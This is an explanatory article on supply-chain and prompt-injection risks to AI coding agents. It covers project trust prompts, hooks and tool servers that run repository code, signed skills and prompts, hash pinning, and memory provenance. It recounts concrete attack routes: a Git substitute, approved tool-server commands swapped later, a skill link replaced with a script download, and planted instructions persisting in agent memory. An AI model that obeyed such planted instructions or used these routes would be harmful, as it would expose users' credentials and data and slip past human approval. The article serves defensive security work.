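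Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can put the boundary there, but argues that users don't know what they are accepting. In Utevsky's view, a reasonable user will take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code in the folder, not letting the folder start programs that can read files outside it. Utevsky also points to an inconsistency. If a project tries to switch on the mode that skips permission requests, Claude Code shows a separate red warning that defaults to refusal. A project that approves its own tool servers triggers no such warning, although those servers can do damage without the model doing anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the red warning is additional protection for one of them, not a sign that the other lacks a boundary.

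Anthropic's rule is clear and easy to apply, and its current prompt does mention that Claude Code can execute files "here." But tool servers aren't confined to the folder, and in 2025 Anthropic itself treated an unclear prompt as a vulnerability, so the wording is hard to dismiss. The argument that the user consented is weakest on build machines, where nobody sees the prompt. Whoever set up the build may have trusted the project, but they could not have read a change that a stranger proposed later.

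Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* raises a separate objection, that the user's trust persists after the files change.

Administrators can avoid relying on the prompt by locking the relevant settings centrally, where project files can't override them. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that Adversa had not often seen organisations do this.

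### Why Codex's hook review missed other routes

Codex has a second check for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has hashed the definition of each hook and skipped the hook until the user reviews that definition, except for hooks that an administrator manages. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. A project can no longer add or change a hook definition and have it run unnoticed.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) examined whether a repository could get the same result without a hook, and found that in Codex it could do so with a tool server. Once the user trusted the project, Codex read the server's definition from the project's configuration and started the server without a second review. Codex had attached that review to hooks, which are only one way a project can start a program.

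The review can also miss a change in what a hook does, because the hash covers only the hook's definition, which may name a script to run. If someone changes the script but not the definition, the hash still matches.

For Claude Code, Datadog Security Labs used a project setting that changes where the harness looks for programs. When Claude Code called Git at startup, it instead ran a program of the same name from the repository. The substitute could pass the request on to the real Git, so the session looked normal. Neither this method nor the one used in Codex required the model to respond or the user to approve a command. Datadog argues that blocking a list of known dangerous settings would not be enough, because any program can treat a setting as an instruction to run something.

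Attackers already use several of these routes. Datadog cites three malicious code packages that installed startup hooks for Claude Code. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that planted the same malicious program in configuration files for seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. A developer looking for hooks would have had to check the other files too.

Both vendors have since narrowed some of the gaps. Four days after Datadog's report, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new check that blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories, according to the article *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). The check doesn't prevent the attack Datadog described, which begins when the user accepts the repository as trusted. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that Codex ignores any project setting that would redirect its requests to another address,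 the kind of setting that leaked a key from Claude Code.

In November 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code finds programs such as Git on Windows. It now skips locations given relative to the current folder, the kind Datadog's example used to point to the repository. The release note mentions only Windows, but the example appears to be for a Mac. Anthropic also now requires the user to trust an added folder separately before that folder can register new plugin sources.

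### What the harness has to hold back

A check protects only what the harness holds back until the check finishes. Secure boot holds back the bootloader this way. To do the same, a harness would have to treat everything in a project as plain data until the user answers. It could not start the project's programs, send requests to an address the project supplies, or call a tool such as Git in a way that lets the project choose what runs. If nobody is there to answer, it would have to ignore the project's configuration or refuse to start, as Claude Code's command-line cloud review now does by default.

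The user's answer to a prompt should also cover only what the prompt disclosed. Utevsky recommends that a project never be able to approve its own tool servers. The user would have to approve each new server by name, with refusal as the default. This would close the tool-server route, but it would not stop Claude Code from running a substitute for Git, because that route involved no tool server.

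Datadog Security Labs doubts that any manual review can establish that a repository is safe, because an attack can succeed if the reviewer misses a single hiding place. It advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

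## What does a signature on a prompt or skill prove?

A trust prompt asks the user to vouch for a folder of files that they probably haven't read. With signatures, the harness could check where each file came from. A company could sign the instruction files and skills that its coding agents should use. A harness that loads only files signed with the company's key would then ignore an AGENTS.md that a website had saved to the Downloads folder, however convincing its text.

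### How to sign text for an agent

The signer first has to fix the exact bytes, because the same text can be stored as different bytes. Windows programs often end each line with two characters where Linux programs use one, and Unicode can represent é as a single character or as an e followed by an accent. Neither difference shows on the screen, but either one changes the hash, so the signature would fail on a copy nobody had tampered with. The signer and the harness therefore agree on a canonical form, a set of rules that gives each text exactly one sequence of bytes.

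The rules also have to prevent two different messages from producing the same bytes. Suppose the signer joins a text to an ID number with nothing in between. "Pay 10" with the number 07 and "Pay 100" with the number 7 both become "Pay 1007", so a signature on one is valid for the other. The signer can prevent this by marking where each field ends.

The signer then hashes the canonical bytes, signs the hash with a private key, and distributes the text with the signature and a certificate. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The harness checks that it accepts the issuer and that the certificate is still valid, then puts the text into canonical form and verifies the signature. If every check passes, it adds the copy it has just checked to the context.

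The harness has to verify the signature in ordinary code. A model that only reads a signature in its context can't reliably verify it, because that takes exact arithmetic on very long numbers. An attacker could also add a sentence claiming that the check had succeeded.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. Normally that is the person named in the certificate, but it could be someone who stole the key.

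The signature does not prove that the text is safe, since a publisher can sign a harmful instruction by mistake or on purpose. It also does not prove that the text is current, so an attacker who can replace files can restore an old version with a security hole. The wrong agent can also load a genuine file. If a company signs instructions that let its test agent wipe a database after each run, and someone copies them to the agent that runs the live service, the signature will still be valid.

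The signer can include a version number, an expiry date and the name of the intended agent in the signed bytes, so that a harness that checks them can reject old or misdirected files. Showing that a file is safe is harder, because the signer can't do it by adding a field.

### Why a signed skill can remain untrusted

A signature shows that a signer endorsed a skill at some point, but not that the skill does only what its description claims. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) therefore proposes a way of loading skills whose central rule is that a skill remains untrusted code, whoever signed it, until someone has verified its behaviour.

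Metere's argument is largely about the people who supervise agents. If nobody has verified a skill, the harness has to ask a person before every irreversible action, and busy people soon approve everything without reading. Metere wants each skill to be verified once, before the agent starts, so that the harness can stop asking about the actions the verification covered.

Metere works for Enclawed, a company whose open-source software of the same name is the reference implementation. In this design, a skill consists of its content, a manifest and a signature over both. The manifest has five mandatory fields:

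- a confidentiality label, comparable to "secret" on a government document
- the capabilities the skill needs, such as contacting a named host, starting a program or making a payment
- the signer's key identifier
- a version number that only goes up
- a verification level

The harness goes through seven steps to load the skill:

1. Read the manifest, and reject it if it has unknown fields or lacks a mandatory one.
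2. Find the signer in the list of trusted signers.
3. Verify the signature over the manifest and the content.
4. Check that this signer may sign skills with this confidentiality label.
5. Check that the person running the agent has clearance for the label.
6. Check that this signer may grant the claimed verification level.
7. Register the declared capabilities with the gate, the part of the harness that permits or blocks actions.

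If any step fails, the harness rejects the skill and logs the failure. Only step 3 verifies a signature. Steps 4 and 6 limit what each key can certify, so someone who steals a junior reviewer's key can't use it to mark a skill as fully tested.

The harness locks the list of trusted signers before it reads any skill, model output or network traffic. After that, nobody can add or remove a signer until the harness restarts, so an agent that follows a planted instruction can't add the attacker's key, but the operator can't remove a stolen key either. Metere thinks the harness should drop a revoked signer's skills at the next action, but lists how to do this as an open problem. This problem matters most for assistants such as OpenClaw that keep running between conversations.

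The version check can also fail. The harness rejects an old manifest if it has a record of a newer one for the same skill. A coding agent that starts in a fresh container each time has no such record, so it would accept an old version unless it could look up the latest number somewhere else. None of the five fields names the intended agent, either, so the instructions for wiping a test database would pass all seven steps on the live service if its agent had the same clearance as the test agent.

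The verification level determines how often the harness asks for approval:

| Level | Evidence | Actions that the harness can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified (the default) | None beyond a valid signature | Each one needs approval |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared capabilities | Declared actions run automatically and others need approval |
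| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to cause damage | As for declared, but the harness also compares its log with what actually changed, and ends the session if they differ |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof covers the skill's behaviour | As for tested |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational. At the declared level, the harness still relaxes its checks because of a signed statement. The signer claims to have examined the skill, which is a stronger claim than having published it, but the harness can't verify how careful the examination was.

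Metere is also inconsistent about actions that the manifest doesn't declare. In the description of the manifest, the gate denies them outright, but under the rules for each level, they go to whatever approval system the operator has chosen. Outright denial is safer because there is no approval step at which a tired person could carelessly allow the action.

Once the harness has loaded a skill, its content and manifest stay fixed for the session. If the agent tries to edit the skill, the harness requires approval and logs the hashes from before and after. An approved edit creates a new skill, which someone has to verify before the next session. Without these rules, an agent could load a verified skill, rewrite it and keep its verified status.

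Metere tested the log comparison and the gate, but not the seven loading steps. The comparison checks that every change to a set of files matches an approved action in the log, and vice versa. In 27,000 simulated runs, a fifth with no faults and the rest with one deliberate fault each, it raised no false alarms and missed no faults. The comparison catches these faults by definition, since each was a mismatch such as a log entry for a change that never happened. The result therefore mostly shows that the software implements the definition correctly. Metere acknowledges that an agent could still write harmful content to an approved file and pass the comparison.

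A harder test used language models from ten families to generate 9,724 requests, about half of them adversarial. The open-source version caught 76.3% of the adversarial requests with no false alarms. A fuller version with a behavioural monitor caught 80.2% and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no real attack, for instance because the attacking model had refused. If so, the gate did better than these figures suggest. The figures don't measure whether the gate would load a badly signed skill.

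### A link that changed after the review

The web pages that a skill directs an agent to read can still change when the skill's own files are fixed for the session. The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026, in research that its investor Sequoia Capital calls Story of Skills in *Partnering with Air*.

According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to build a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a skill marketplace's GitHub repository, which had about 36,000 stars, a measure of popularity. The marketplace accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share the repository's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

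The skill's files told the agent to install a software kit by following setup instructions kept at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used it to reach anything the agent could.

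AIR says that about 26,000 agents ran the skill, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace when it published them. The method would work just as well if fewer agents had run the skill.

One of the safety verdicts is still public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 23 April, rates a skill with the same name and link as safe. The auditor noticed the link but described the address as the vendor's own and the installation as standard. The address belonged to AIR, not Google. Checking who owned it could have raised suspicion regardless of what the page contained that day.

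A signature on the skill would not have revealed the replacement, because it would have covered the web address but not the page at that address. The skill's files didn't change in the swap, so their hash stayed the same and the signature would have remained valid. An encrypted web connection wouldn't have helped either, because it confirms only that the agent has reached the site at that address, which belonged to AIR.

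*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the case through the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub, and attributes the weakness to the difference between review time and runtime. This time-of-check to time-of-use gap stays open for as long as anyone uses the skill.

Metere's verification levels might not have closed this gap. A skill that installs a software kit would reasonably declare that it needs to start programs. Unless the manifest limited this to particular commands, a harness that accepted the skill as declared could have run AIR's script without asking for approval. A test would have used the genuine page, and the skill would have kept that test result because the skill itself never changed.

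The publisher can make the signature cover the linked documentation by including it in the signed package. Alternatively, the manifest can contain the page's hash, and the harness can refuse the page if its hash doesn't match. Using a hash makes the skill harder to maintain, since even a corrected typo on the page would stop the skill from working until someone reviewed and signed it again. If the page tells the agent to follow further links, those pages also need to be included or hashed.

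Links can also turn bad when the skill's author is honest. Sequoia Capital reports that AIR found 925 skills that depended on dead links, registered the addresses and gained control of roughly 134,000 agents. These are again AIR's own numbers, passed on by an investor. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that placeholder addresses, the kind that authors put in examples, had begun to redirect some visitors to scams. An honest author's signature on any of these skills would still be valid.

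### Signed prompts that carry their history

A skill exists before the session starts, so someone can review it before signing it. But many of an agent's instructions appear only during the session, as the agent breaks the user's request into smaller tasks for its tools or for other agents. A sentence planted in a document can add a harmful task among those tasks. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing each instruction together with a record of the one it came from.

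Each of these authenticated prompts contains its text, an identifier, a reference to its parent and a policy listing what it may and may not access. A signature covers all of this. A child prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent and of the root, which is the user's original request. Its policy combines the parent's with those of the tool and the organisation:

allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

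denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

The child may access only what all three allow and none denies. It therefore keeps every restriction its parent had and may have more. Suppose a user asks for an analysis of a sales report under a policy that denies access to password files. A planted instruction leads the agent to search for login settings, list a folder, and then open a password file. The search and the listing may succeed, but opening the file fails because each prompt inherited the denial.

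Software outside the model does the checking. Rajagopalan and Rao place a policy enforcement point, a small piece of ordinary code, in front of each tool. It verifies the signature, works out the combined policy and refuses the call if either check fails.

The signature does little against prompt injection, because the agent's own key signs the child prompts. If a planted sentence persuades the model to request a password file, the agent signs that request like any other. A companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), gives an example in which the request has a valid signature but the policy blocks it. The signature is meant to stop anyone from altering the request or substituting a looser policy on the way to the tool. If the policy lets the agent email customers, a planted instruction to send them a false message would pass. Rajagopalan and Rao accept that they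 can't prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and consider writing good policies the biggest limitation.

Their checking algorithm also seems to verify the signature on the current request but not the parent's signature, although one of their worked scenarios does include that check. Without it, a compromised agent could drop a restriction the user had set, leaving only the tool's and the organisation's rules.

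Rajagopalan and Rao report that these defences caught every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They promise full details of the evaluation in appendices once the paper is accepted. In one category, the attacker rewords a forbidden request to make it look harmless. To catch this, an optional model scores how far the request has drifted from the user's original one. Rajagopalan and Rao elsewhere describe that layer as advisory, so the result for this category depends on a model's judgement as well as on cryptography.

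The companion paper tests 11 attack patterns in 18 variants across agent frameworks and configurations, for a total of 174 test cases. The defences blocked every attack without a false alarm. In the paper's classification, policy rules stop ten of the 11 patterns. The exception is session fixation, in which an attacker tricks someone into using a session that the attacker already controls. The text adds that stopping supply-chain attacks requires signed code as well as rules.

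Rajagopalan and Rao also recreated two reported attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on GitHub's MCP server, and blocked both with rules that denied access to stored credentials. Perfect scores are less surprising when testers know what the attacker wants before they write the rules, since an operator has to write them without knowing that. The checks are fast, though. Signing takes about a tenth of a millisecond, and the whole check on a local tool call takes less than a millisecond.

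### Hashes inside the prompt

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) is a framework from contributors at companies including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Meta. It places integrity information in the context itself by wrapping each user message and tool result in a pair of tags, each containing a short hash. A software module computes the hash from the content, its origin and other details of the request. The module can then validate the text before the model processes it, and developers can have it reject text whose hash is wrong.

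The protection depends on whether the hash uses a secret key. Neelou and colleagues compare it to a keyed method for authenticating requests between programs, but their description of the module doesn't mention a key. Without one, anyone who can rewrite both the text and the tag can compute a matching hash. The hashes in their examples have eight hexadecimal digits, though they may have been shortened for print. Eight digits allow about 4.3 billion values, few enough that an ordinary computer could find a different text with the same hash.

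Software checks the hashes, but the model has to apply most of the other protections. The tags mark outside material as untrusted, and the context also includes instructions not to follow commands found in that material. In one of the framework's examples, an agent retrieves a batch of emails, one containing a planted instruction. The tag around the emails has its own hash, which would be correct because the planted text is exactly what the tool returned. The attack fails because the model detects the planted instruction and does not follow it.

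Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret these security instructions differently or follow them only in part. They say the instructions significantly reduce successful attacks, but they report no tests of the framework. A separate control, which they call a behaviour certificate, lists the tools and files an agent may use. Software enforces the list, so this control doesn't rely on the model to detect anything.

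### What the registries check

Public skill registries have so far relied more on scanning than on signing. Metere complains that most harnesses trust a skill once it has a valid signature and the right clearance, and notes that the current skill format has no field for a verification level. If, as Li and colleagues concluded, agents install skills without signatures, many harnesses don't require even a signature.

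Vercel has connected its skill registry, skills.sh, to three scanners, and another registry, ClawHub, has its own detector for malicious skills. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got past all four, and Cisco's scanner, three weeks before AIR published its demonstration. An attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, then submit that version. A scanner's approval also doesn't verify who published the skill.

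The main coding agents can pin a plugin, which can bundle skills with hooks and tool servers, to a commit, a version of the source code that Git identifies by its hash. Pinning fixes the plugin's contents but doesn't establish who wrote them. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that an attacker could replace a trusted plugin in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini even if it was pinned, and that users had to update the agent itself to fix the flaw.

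If registries introduced publisher signatures, their value would depend largely on who could get a key. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign on skills.sh that the security company Zenity Labs uncovered. Attackers copied real skills under similar names, waited for downloads to build up, and then made the copies steal credentials. One family had more than 1.7 million installs, though this counts downloads, not victims. If anyone with an account could get a key, these attackers could have signed their copies too. The signatures would have shown that the same account published every version, which helps when someone hijacks another person's skill but not when the publisher was dishonest from the start.

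An organisation can avoid this by keeping its own short list of signers. The Hacker News recommends bringing in new skills through a single source that the organisation controls. The organisation could review each skill there and sign it with its own key, so its agents would need to trust only that key.

In Metere's design, the operator decides which signers go on the list. In *Authenticated Workflows*, every agent and tool gets its own key pair when it registers, and each session uses temporary keys that expire automatically. Enforcement points look up public keys in a central registry, where administrators can revoke a key immediately. This is quicker than waiting for a restart, but everyone has to trust the registry, and *Authenticated Workflows* assumes that attackers can't compromise it.

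Revoking a publisher's stolen key also invalidates the skills the publisher signed honestly. A harness could still accept signatures dated before the theft, but the thief can put any date on a new signature. A third party therefore has to confirm the date, such as a timestamping service that signs the skill's hash along with the time the hash arrived.

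## What does pinning a hash catch, and who approves a change?

A harness can check a signature only if it already accepts the signer's key, and nobody has set up such a key for most of what a coding agent loads. Hash pinning needs no key. When the user approves a file, the harness computes the file's hash and stores it. At every later start, it computes the hash again and, if the hash has changed, refuses to load the file until someone approves the new version.

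The stored hash, or pin, matches only one version, so it also rejects old versions that a signature check might accept. Legitimate updates fail the check too, so each one needs its own approval.

Pinning also depends heavily on the first approval. A user who opens a new project rarely has the correct hashes from an independent source, so the harness records whatever it finds, a practice called trust on first use. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, usually treats a server's key this way. It shows the key's fingerprint at the first connection, stores the key once the user accepts it, and warns the user if the key later changes. If an attacker intercepts the first connection and the user accepts the key, SSH stores the attacker's key. Similarly, if an instruction file is already poisoned when the user approves it, the poisoned version passes every later check, and the user gets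 a warning only when somebody repairs the file.

### A worked example

Suppose a project's settings file makes the harness start a tool server with one tool, which looks up customers' orders. The user reads and approves the settings file and the tool's description. As in the boot example, two-digit numbers stand in for real digests. The harness stores 31 for the settings file and 58 for the description.

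| What changed since the approval | Settings file | Tool description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 58 | The agent starts |
| A colleague gives the server 60 seconds to respond instead of 30 | 74 | 58 | The harness stops |
| An intruder replaces the program that runs as the server | 19 | 58 | The harness stops |
| The tool's developer explains which date format to use | 31 | 22 | The harness stops |
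| The tool's operator adds an instruction to send customers' details elsewhere | 31 | 90 | The harness stops |

The hashes distinguish the unchanged start from the other four and show which item changed, but they can't tell the colleague's edit from the intruder's. A good hash function gives an unrelated result for any change, so the distance from 31 to 74 or to 19 doesn't show how large or harmful an edit was.

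Somebody therefore has to read the new text. The harness can show the old and new versions side by side, but only if it kept a copy of the approved text or can get one from the project's history, because nobody can recover a file from its hash.

### Approving a name instead of a command

In 2025, the code editor Cursor asked users to approve each tool server that a project defined, but it recorded only the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that someone with write access to a shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then put a different command under the same name. Each time the colleague opened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking for approval again.

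The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. Cursor released a fixed version, 1.3, on 29 July. Its release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggers a new approval request. Microsoft's VS Code similarly requires users to confirm that they trust a tool server when they add it and again when its configuration changes, according to the documentation that Mindgard quotes.

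Cursor could have ignored the added space by converting the settings to a canonical form before hashing them. That would save few approval prompts, since people rarely edit the file. It would be risky for text that the model reads, because a change that is invisible on screen can still reach the model.

### Approving a folder for good

In February 2026, the security company Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about a similar weakness. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI recorded that the user had trusted a folder but did not check whether the folder's configuration had changed since. If a later commit replaced a tool server's command, the agent ran the new command the next time the user updated and opened the project, without showing a prompt or a list of changes. To exploit this, an attacker needs a way to change the project, such as a colleague's compromised laptop or a stolen access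 token.

Mindgard found nine more routes with the same gap in Claude Code. Some ran code, and others leaked data or allowed prompt injection. In Codex, a changed project file could also affect the sandbox and approval settings. Codex already had most of a pinning check, because it computed a fingerprint of the project's configuration, but it didn't use the fingerprint to withdraw trust.

In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt reports an independent test of two versions of Claude Code. When a user approved a tool server, Claude Code stored only the server's name, as Cursor had. If the user approved all of a project's servers, the approval also covered any server that someone added later.

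All three vendors closed Mindgard's reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. They all held that trusting a folder means trusting its future contents, and Anthropic expects users to catch bad changes through ordinary code review. OpenAI also raised approval fatigue, where people see so many requests that they accept them without reading. If several developer tools each asked about changes, the prompts would overlap.

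Mindgard replies that users can't tell from the trust prompt that they are accepting every future change, including changes by people who haven't joined the project yet. It doubts that code review is enough, because a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a forty-file update, especially if they don't know that the word determines which program starts. As for fatigue, it argues that settings for tool servers and hooks often stay the same for months, so most users would see no prompts in an ordinary week.

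Mindgard doesn't measure how often these files change, but Cursor and VS Code both prompt the user after a change, which suggests that the prompts are tolerable. A better argument for the vendors, which Anthropic made to Belt, is that anyone who can change this file already has significant trust within the project. The same person could usually change the project's test scripts, which the developer will run anyway, and pinning the agent's settings wouldn't prevent that. Pinning would still block an attack that works before the user has asked the agent to do anything, through a file that few reviewers know can start programs.

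GitHub says users of its Copilot CLI can trust a folder for one session or for all future ones, and should choose the longer option only if they are sure the folder will always be safe. This at least makes the duration of trust explicit, but users who choose the longer option still have to predict what other people will put in the folder.

### Who should approve

Approval fatigue is a more serious problem for instruction files, which a team may edit every few days. It also grows with the size of the team. If 50 developers pin the same file, one legitimate edit produces 50 prompts, and 49 of them go to people who didn't make the change and may not know the reason for it.

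One person could instead review the edit for everyone. Mindgard cites a similar control in GitHub's build service as a precedent: when an outsider proposes a change to a project, a maintainer may have to approve the automated run before it starts. For an agent's startup files, a reviewer could approve the new version and send its hash to every developer's machine. Each machine would then have to verify that the hash came from the reviewer, which requires a signature or a server that all the machines trust. Pinning avoids this requirement only if each user approves changes individually.

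### What has changed since Mindgard's reports

OpenAI has introduced pinning for hooks in Codex, which uses a stored hash to review them. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that the review also covers hooks in plugins, so installing a plugin doesn't approve its hooks. Tool servers still had no such review when Datadog Security Labs tested Codex in August 2026.

Gemini CLI also fingerprints a project's hooks. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, if a hook's name or command changes, the program treats it as new and warns the user before running it. The document is undated, so the check may predate February. Trust in the folder as a whole still doesn't expire. Google's *Trusted Folders* says Gemini CLI asks only once whether to trust each folder, and only if the user has switched the feature on.

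Fewer people now depend on that design. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that Gemini CLI would stop serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs those users to Antigravity products and says business subscribers keep their access.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have added a check for changed tool servers. It documents how a user approves a project's servers and resets those approvals, but doesn't mention asking the user again after a server changes. In November 2026, Anthropic did add a similar check to Claude Code's remote control, where a user can now name a settings file that applies to every session it starts. If the file changes, Anthropic says, no new session starts until the user restarts remote control. Restarting works as an approval, though the user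 could do it without looking at the change.

### Pinning tool descriptions

A pin on the settings file doesn't cover the tool descriptions, because the server sends those when the harness connects.

The harness can pin each tool separately. When the user approves a tool, the harness puts the tool's name, description and input definition into canonical form and stores their hash. On later connections, it checks each tool against its stored hash before adding anything to the context, because a description can influence the model as soon as the model reads it. If one description has changed, the harness can withhold that tool and let the agent use the rest.

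Checking only at startup would leave a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An MCP server can send a notification mid-session that its tools have changed, and Anthropic says that Claude Code then fetches the new list automatically. A harness that pins tool descriptions would have to repeat the comparison at every update.

Claude Code can also start with a list of tools saved in an earlier session and connect to the remote server only when the model first calls one of them. This feature is off by default for most users. When it is on, a startup check would compare the saved list with the pins and find no difference, even if the server's operator had since rewritten every tool description.

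A matching description doesn't prove that the tool still does the same thing. The operator can change the program without changing the description, or return harmful instructions in the tool's results. Pinning also works badly for some legitimate servers. If a server builds its descriptions from live data, such as the names of the databases a user can search, each new database would require another approval.

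### Files that the pins miss

The Codex hook check showed that a pin can cover a hook's definition but miss the script the hook runs. Mindgard recommends hashing every file that a pinned file refers to, directly or through other files.

This is harder when a reference leads outside the project. Belt describes a tool server whose settings name a package that the harness downloads from a public code library and runs. As with the web page that AIR's skill linked to, an attacker can replace the package without changing the settings or their hash. The project would have to name an exact version and pin both the package itself and any other packages it downloads.

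A list of pins can miss new files because it has no entry for a file that didn't exist when the user approved the project. Cursor's rules for what its agent could write had a similar gap. *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the agent needed approval to edit certain sensitive files but not to create them. In a project without a tool-server file, a planted instruction could lead the agent to create one, and Cursor could then run the attacker's code. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9.

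A pinning harness therefore has to check every place it would load a file from, and treat an unexpected file as a change. A missing file also matters, since it may have contained the hook that blocked dangerous commands. Mindgard's proposal covers both additions and deletions.

### Where the harness keeps its pins

Anyone who can edit both a file and its pin can make the two match. Coding agents tend to keep their approval records in ordinary files. Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI store their lists of trusted folders in the user's home directory, and Codex stores its hook hashes in the user's configuration file. docs.rs' *sidekick 0.7.0* documents a harmless add-on that can write those hashes itself, so the user can skip the review.

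Keeping the pins out of the repository stops an attacker who can only contribute to the project, as in the cases Mindgard and Check Point described. It doesn't stop a program running under the user's account, and it doesn't reliably stop the agent, which can often write to its own settings files. An agent that followed a planted instruction could change a file and then update its pin.

Claude Code needs an extra precaution because it can keep approvals in a local settings file inside the project folder, where a repository could supply its own copy. Anthropic says Claude Code uses Git to check whether the file belongs to the repository, and normally applies the file's approvals only after the user has trusted the folder. Before version 2.1.207, it could apply them in a folder the user had never trusted.

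An organisation can put the records beyond the user's control. In Codex, administrators can supply their own hooks and have the program ignore all others. According to OpenAI, Codex doesn't distribute the scripts those hooks run, so the organisation has to protect them separately. Claude Code keeps a local copy of the settings an organisation manages through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says that since late October 2026, Claude Code has refused a stored copy that fails verification, and its file tools have asked before editing that copy.

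A harness could verify a signed list of pins the same way. But someone could restore last month's list along with last month's files, as with signed skills.

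## How can memory that changes every session be verified?

Pinning suits a settings file that rarely changes, but an agent's memory has to change to be useful. If a coding agent notes on Monday that the project has moved to a new database, its memory will have a different hash on Tuesday, and a harness that had pinned the old version would refuse to load it. Asking the user to approve each new version would add at least one prompt per session and soon cause approval fatigue. Nobody can supply the right hash in advance, because it depends on what the agent learns.

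Memory is also worth attacking because planted text can outlast the session that brought it in. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on securing agents' memory, cites an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which one untrusted tool call plants an instruction that lies dormant until a later session. An attacker who can change the stored files doesn't need to fool the agent first. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites work in which small changes to stored memory affected agents built on ElizaOS, a framework whose agents manage significant cryptocurrency holdings.

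A harness can check how the memory was produced even without an approved copy to compare it with. It can sign each entry to show who wrote it, and link the entries in a chain of hashes so that nobody can remove an earlier one undetected. It can also keep the latest digest on a different machine, so that someone who controls the agent's machine can't pass off last month's memory as today's.

### Signing each entry

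*Clawed and Dangerous* compared 12 defences for agents and found that none explicitly protects stored memory from alteration. Its appendix sketches what a protected entry might look like, but describes the sketch as illustrative and not validated in production.

The sample entry records that the user prefers pytest, a Python testing tool, over a rival. It contains the text and its hash, the session, the user's request, the tool call that supplied the information and the permission under which the agent saved it. The entry expires after a year, and a quarantine flag can take it out of use sooner if it becomes suspect. The platform's memory service signs the entry.

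The sample also shows how much depends on whoever fills in the fields. It labels the preference as trusted information from the user, although the agent read it in a project file that other contributors may be able to edit. In the same appendix, a sample log entry for the tool call that read the file labels the output only as coming from the workspace. A signature would protect either label equally well.

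### Tracing where a memory came from

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to prevent what they call laundering, in which untrusted text gains trust by passing through an agent's memory. For example, an agent might read a web page with a planted instruction and save a summary that includes it. The summary's signature is valid because the agent did write it. Many sessions later, the agent retrieves the summary as one of its own notes and acts on the instruction.

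In MemLineage, each entry therefore records its parents, meaning the entries that the model had in its context when it wrote the new one. It also records a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page), with 1 and 2 for entries that the model derived from trusted and untrusted material. The signature covers both fields, so an attacker can't relabel an entry later. The software sets the level of a new entry by this rule:

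trust(new entry) = the highest trust number among parents with w > τ

Here w is a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly a parent influenced the new entry, and τ is a threshold the operator chooses. Higher numbers are less safe, so one untrusted parent with enough influence makes the new entry untrusted.

The agent can still use an untrusted memory to answer a question. But before a sensitive action, such as sending an email or making a payment, a gate outside the model checks the labels on the memories the action is based on and blocks the action if any of them derives from an untrusted source.

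The hard part is measuring how much each parent influenced a note. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which catches every recorded parent but also marks notes that an untrusted page barely affected. Another method asks a second language model to score the influence. Ouyang and Hou simulated such a model with scores that start at 0.9 for the first rewriting and fall by 30% with each later one, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the note keeps its untrusted label through four rewritings and loses it at the fifth.

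The entry then becomes fully trusted, because MemLineage defaults to full trust when no parent passes the threshold. The same happens if the agent saves an entry without recording its parents. An operator can refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but this also blocks actions based on a legitimate reminder that the user stored directly, since it has no parent either. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an agent that handles money.

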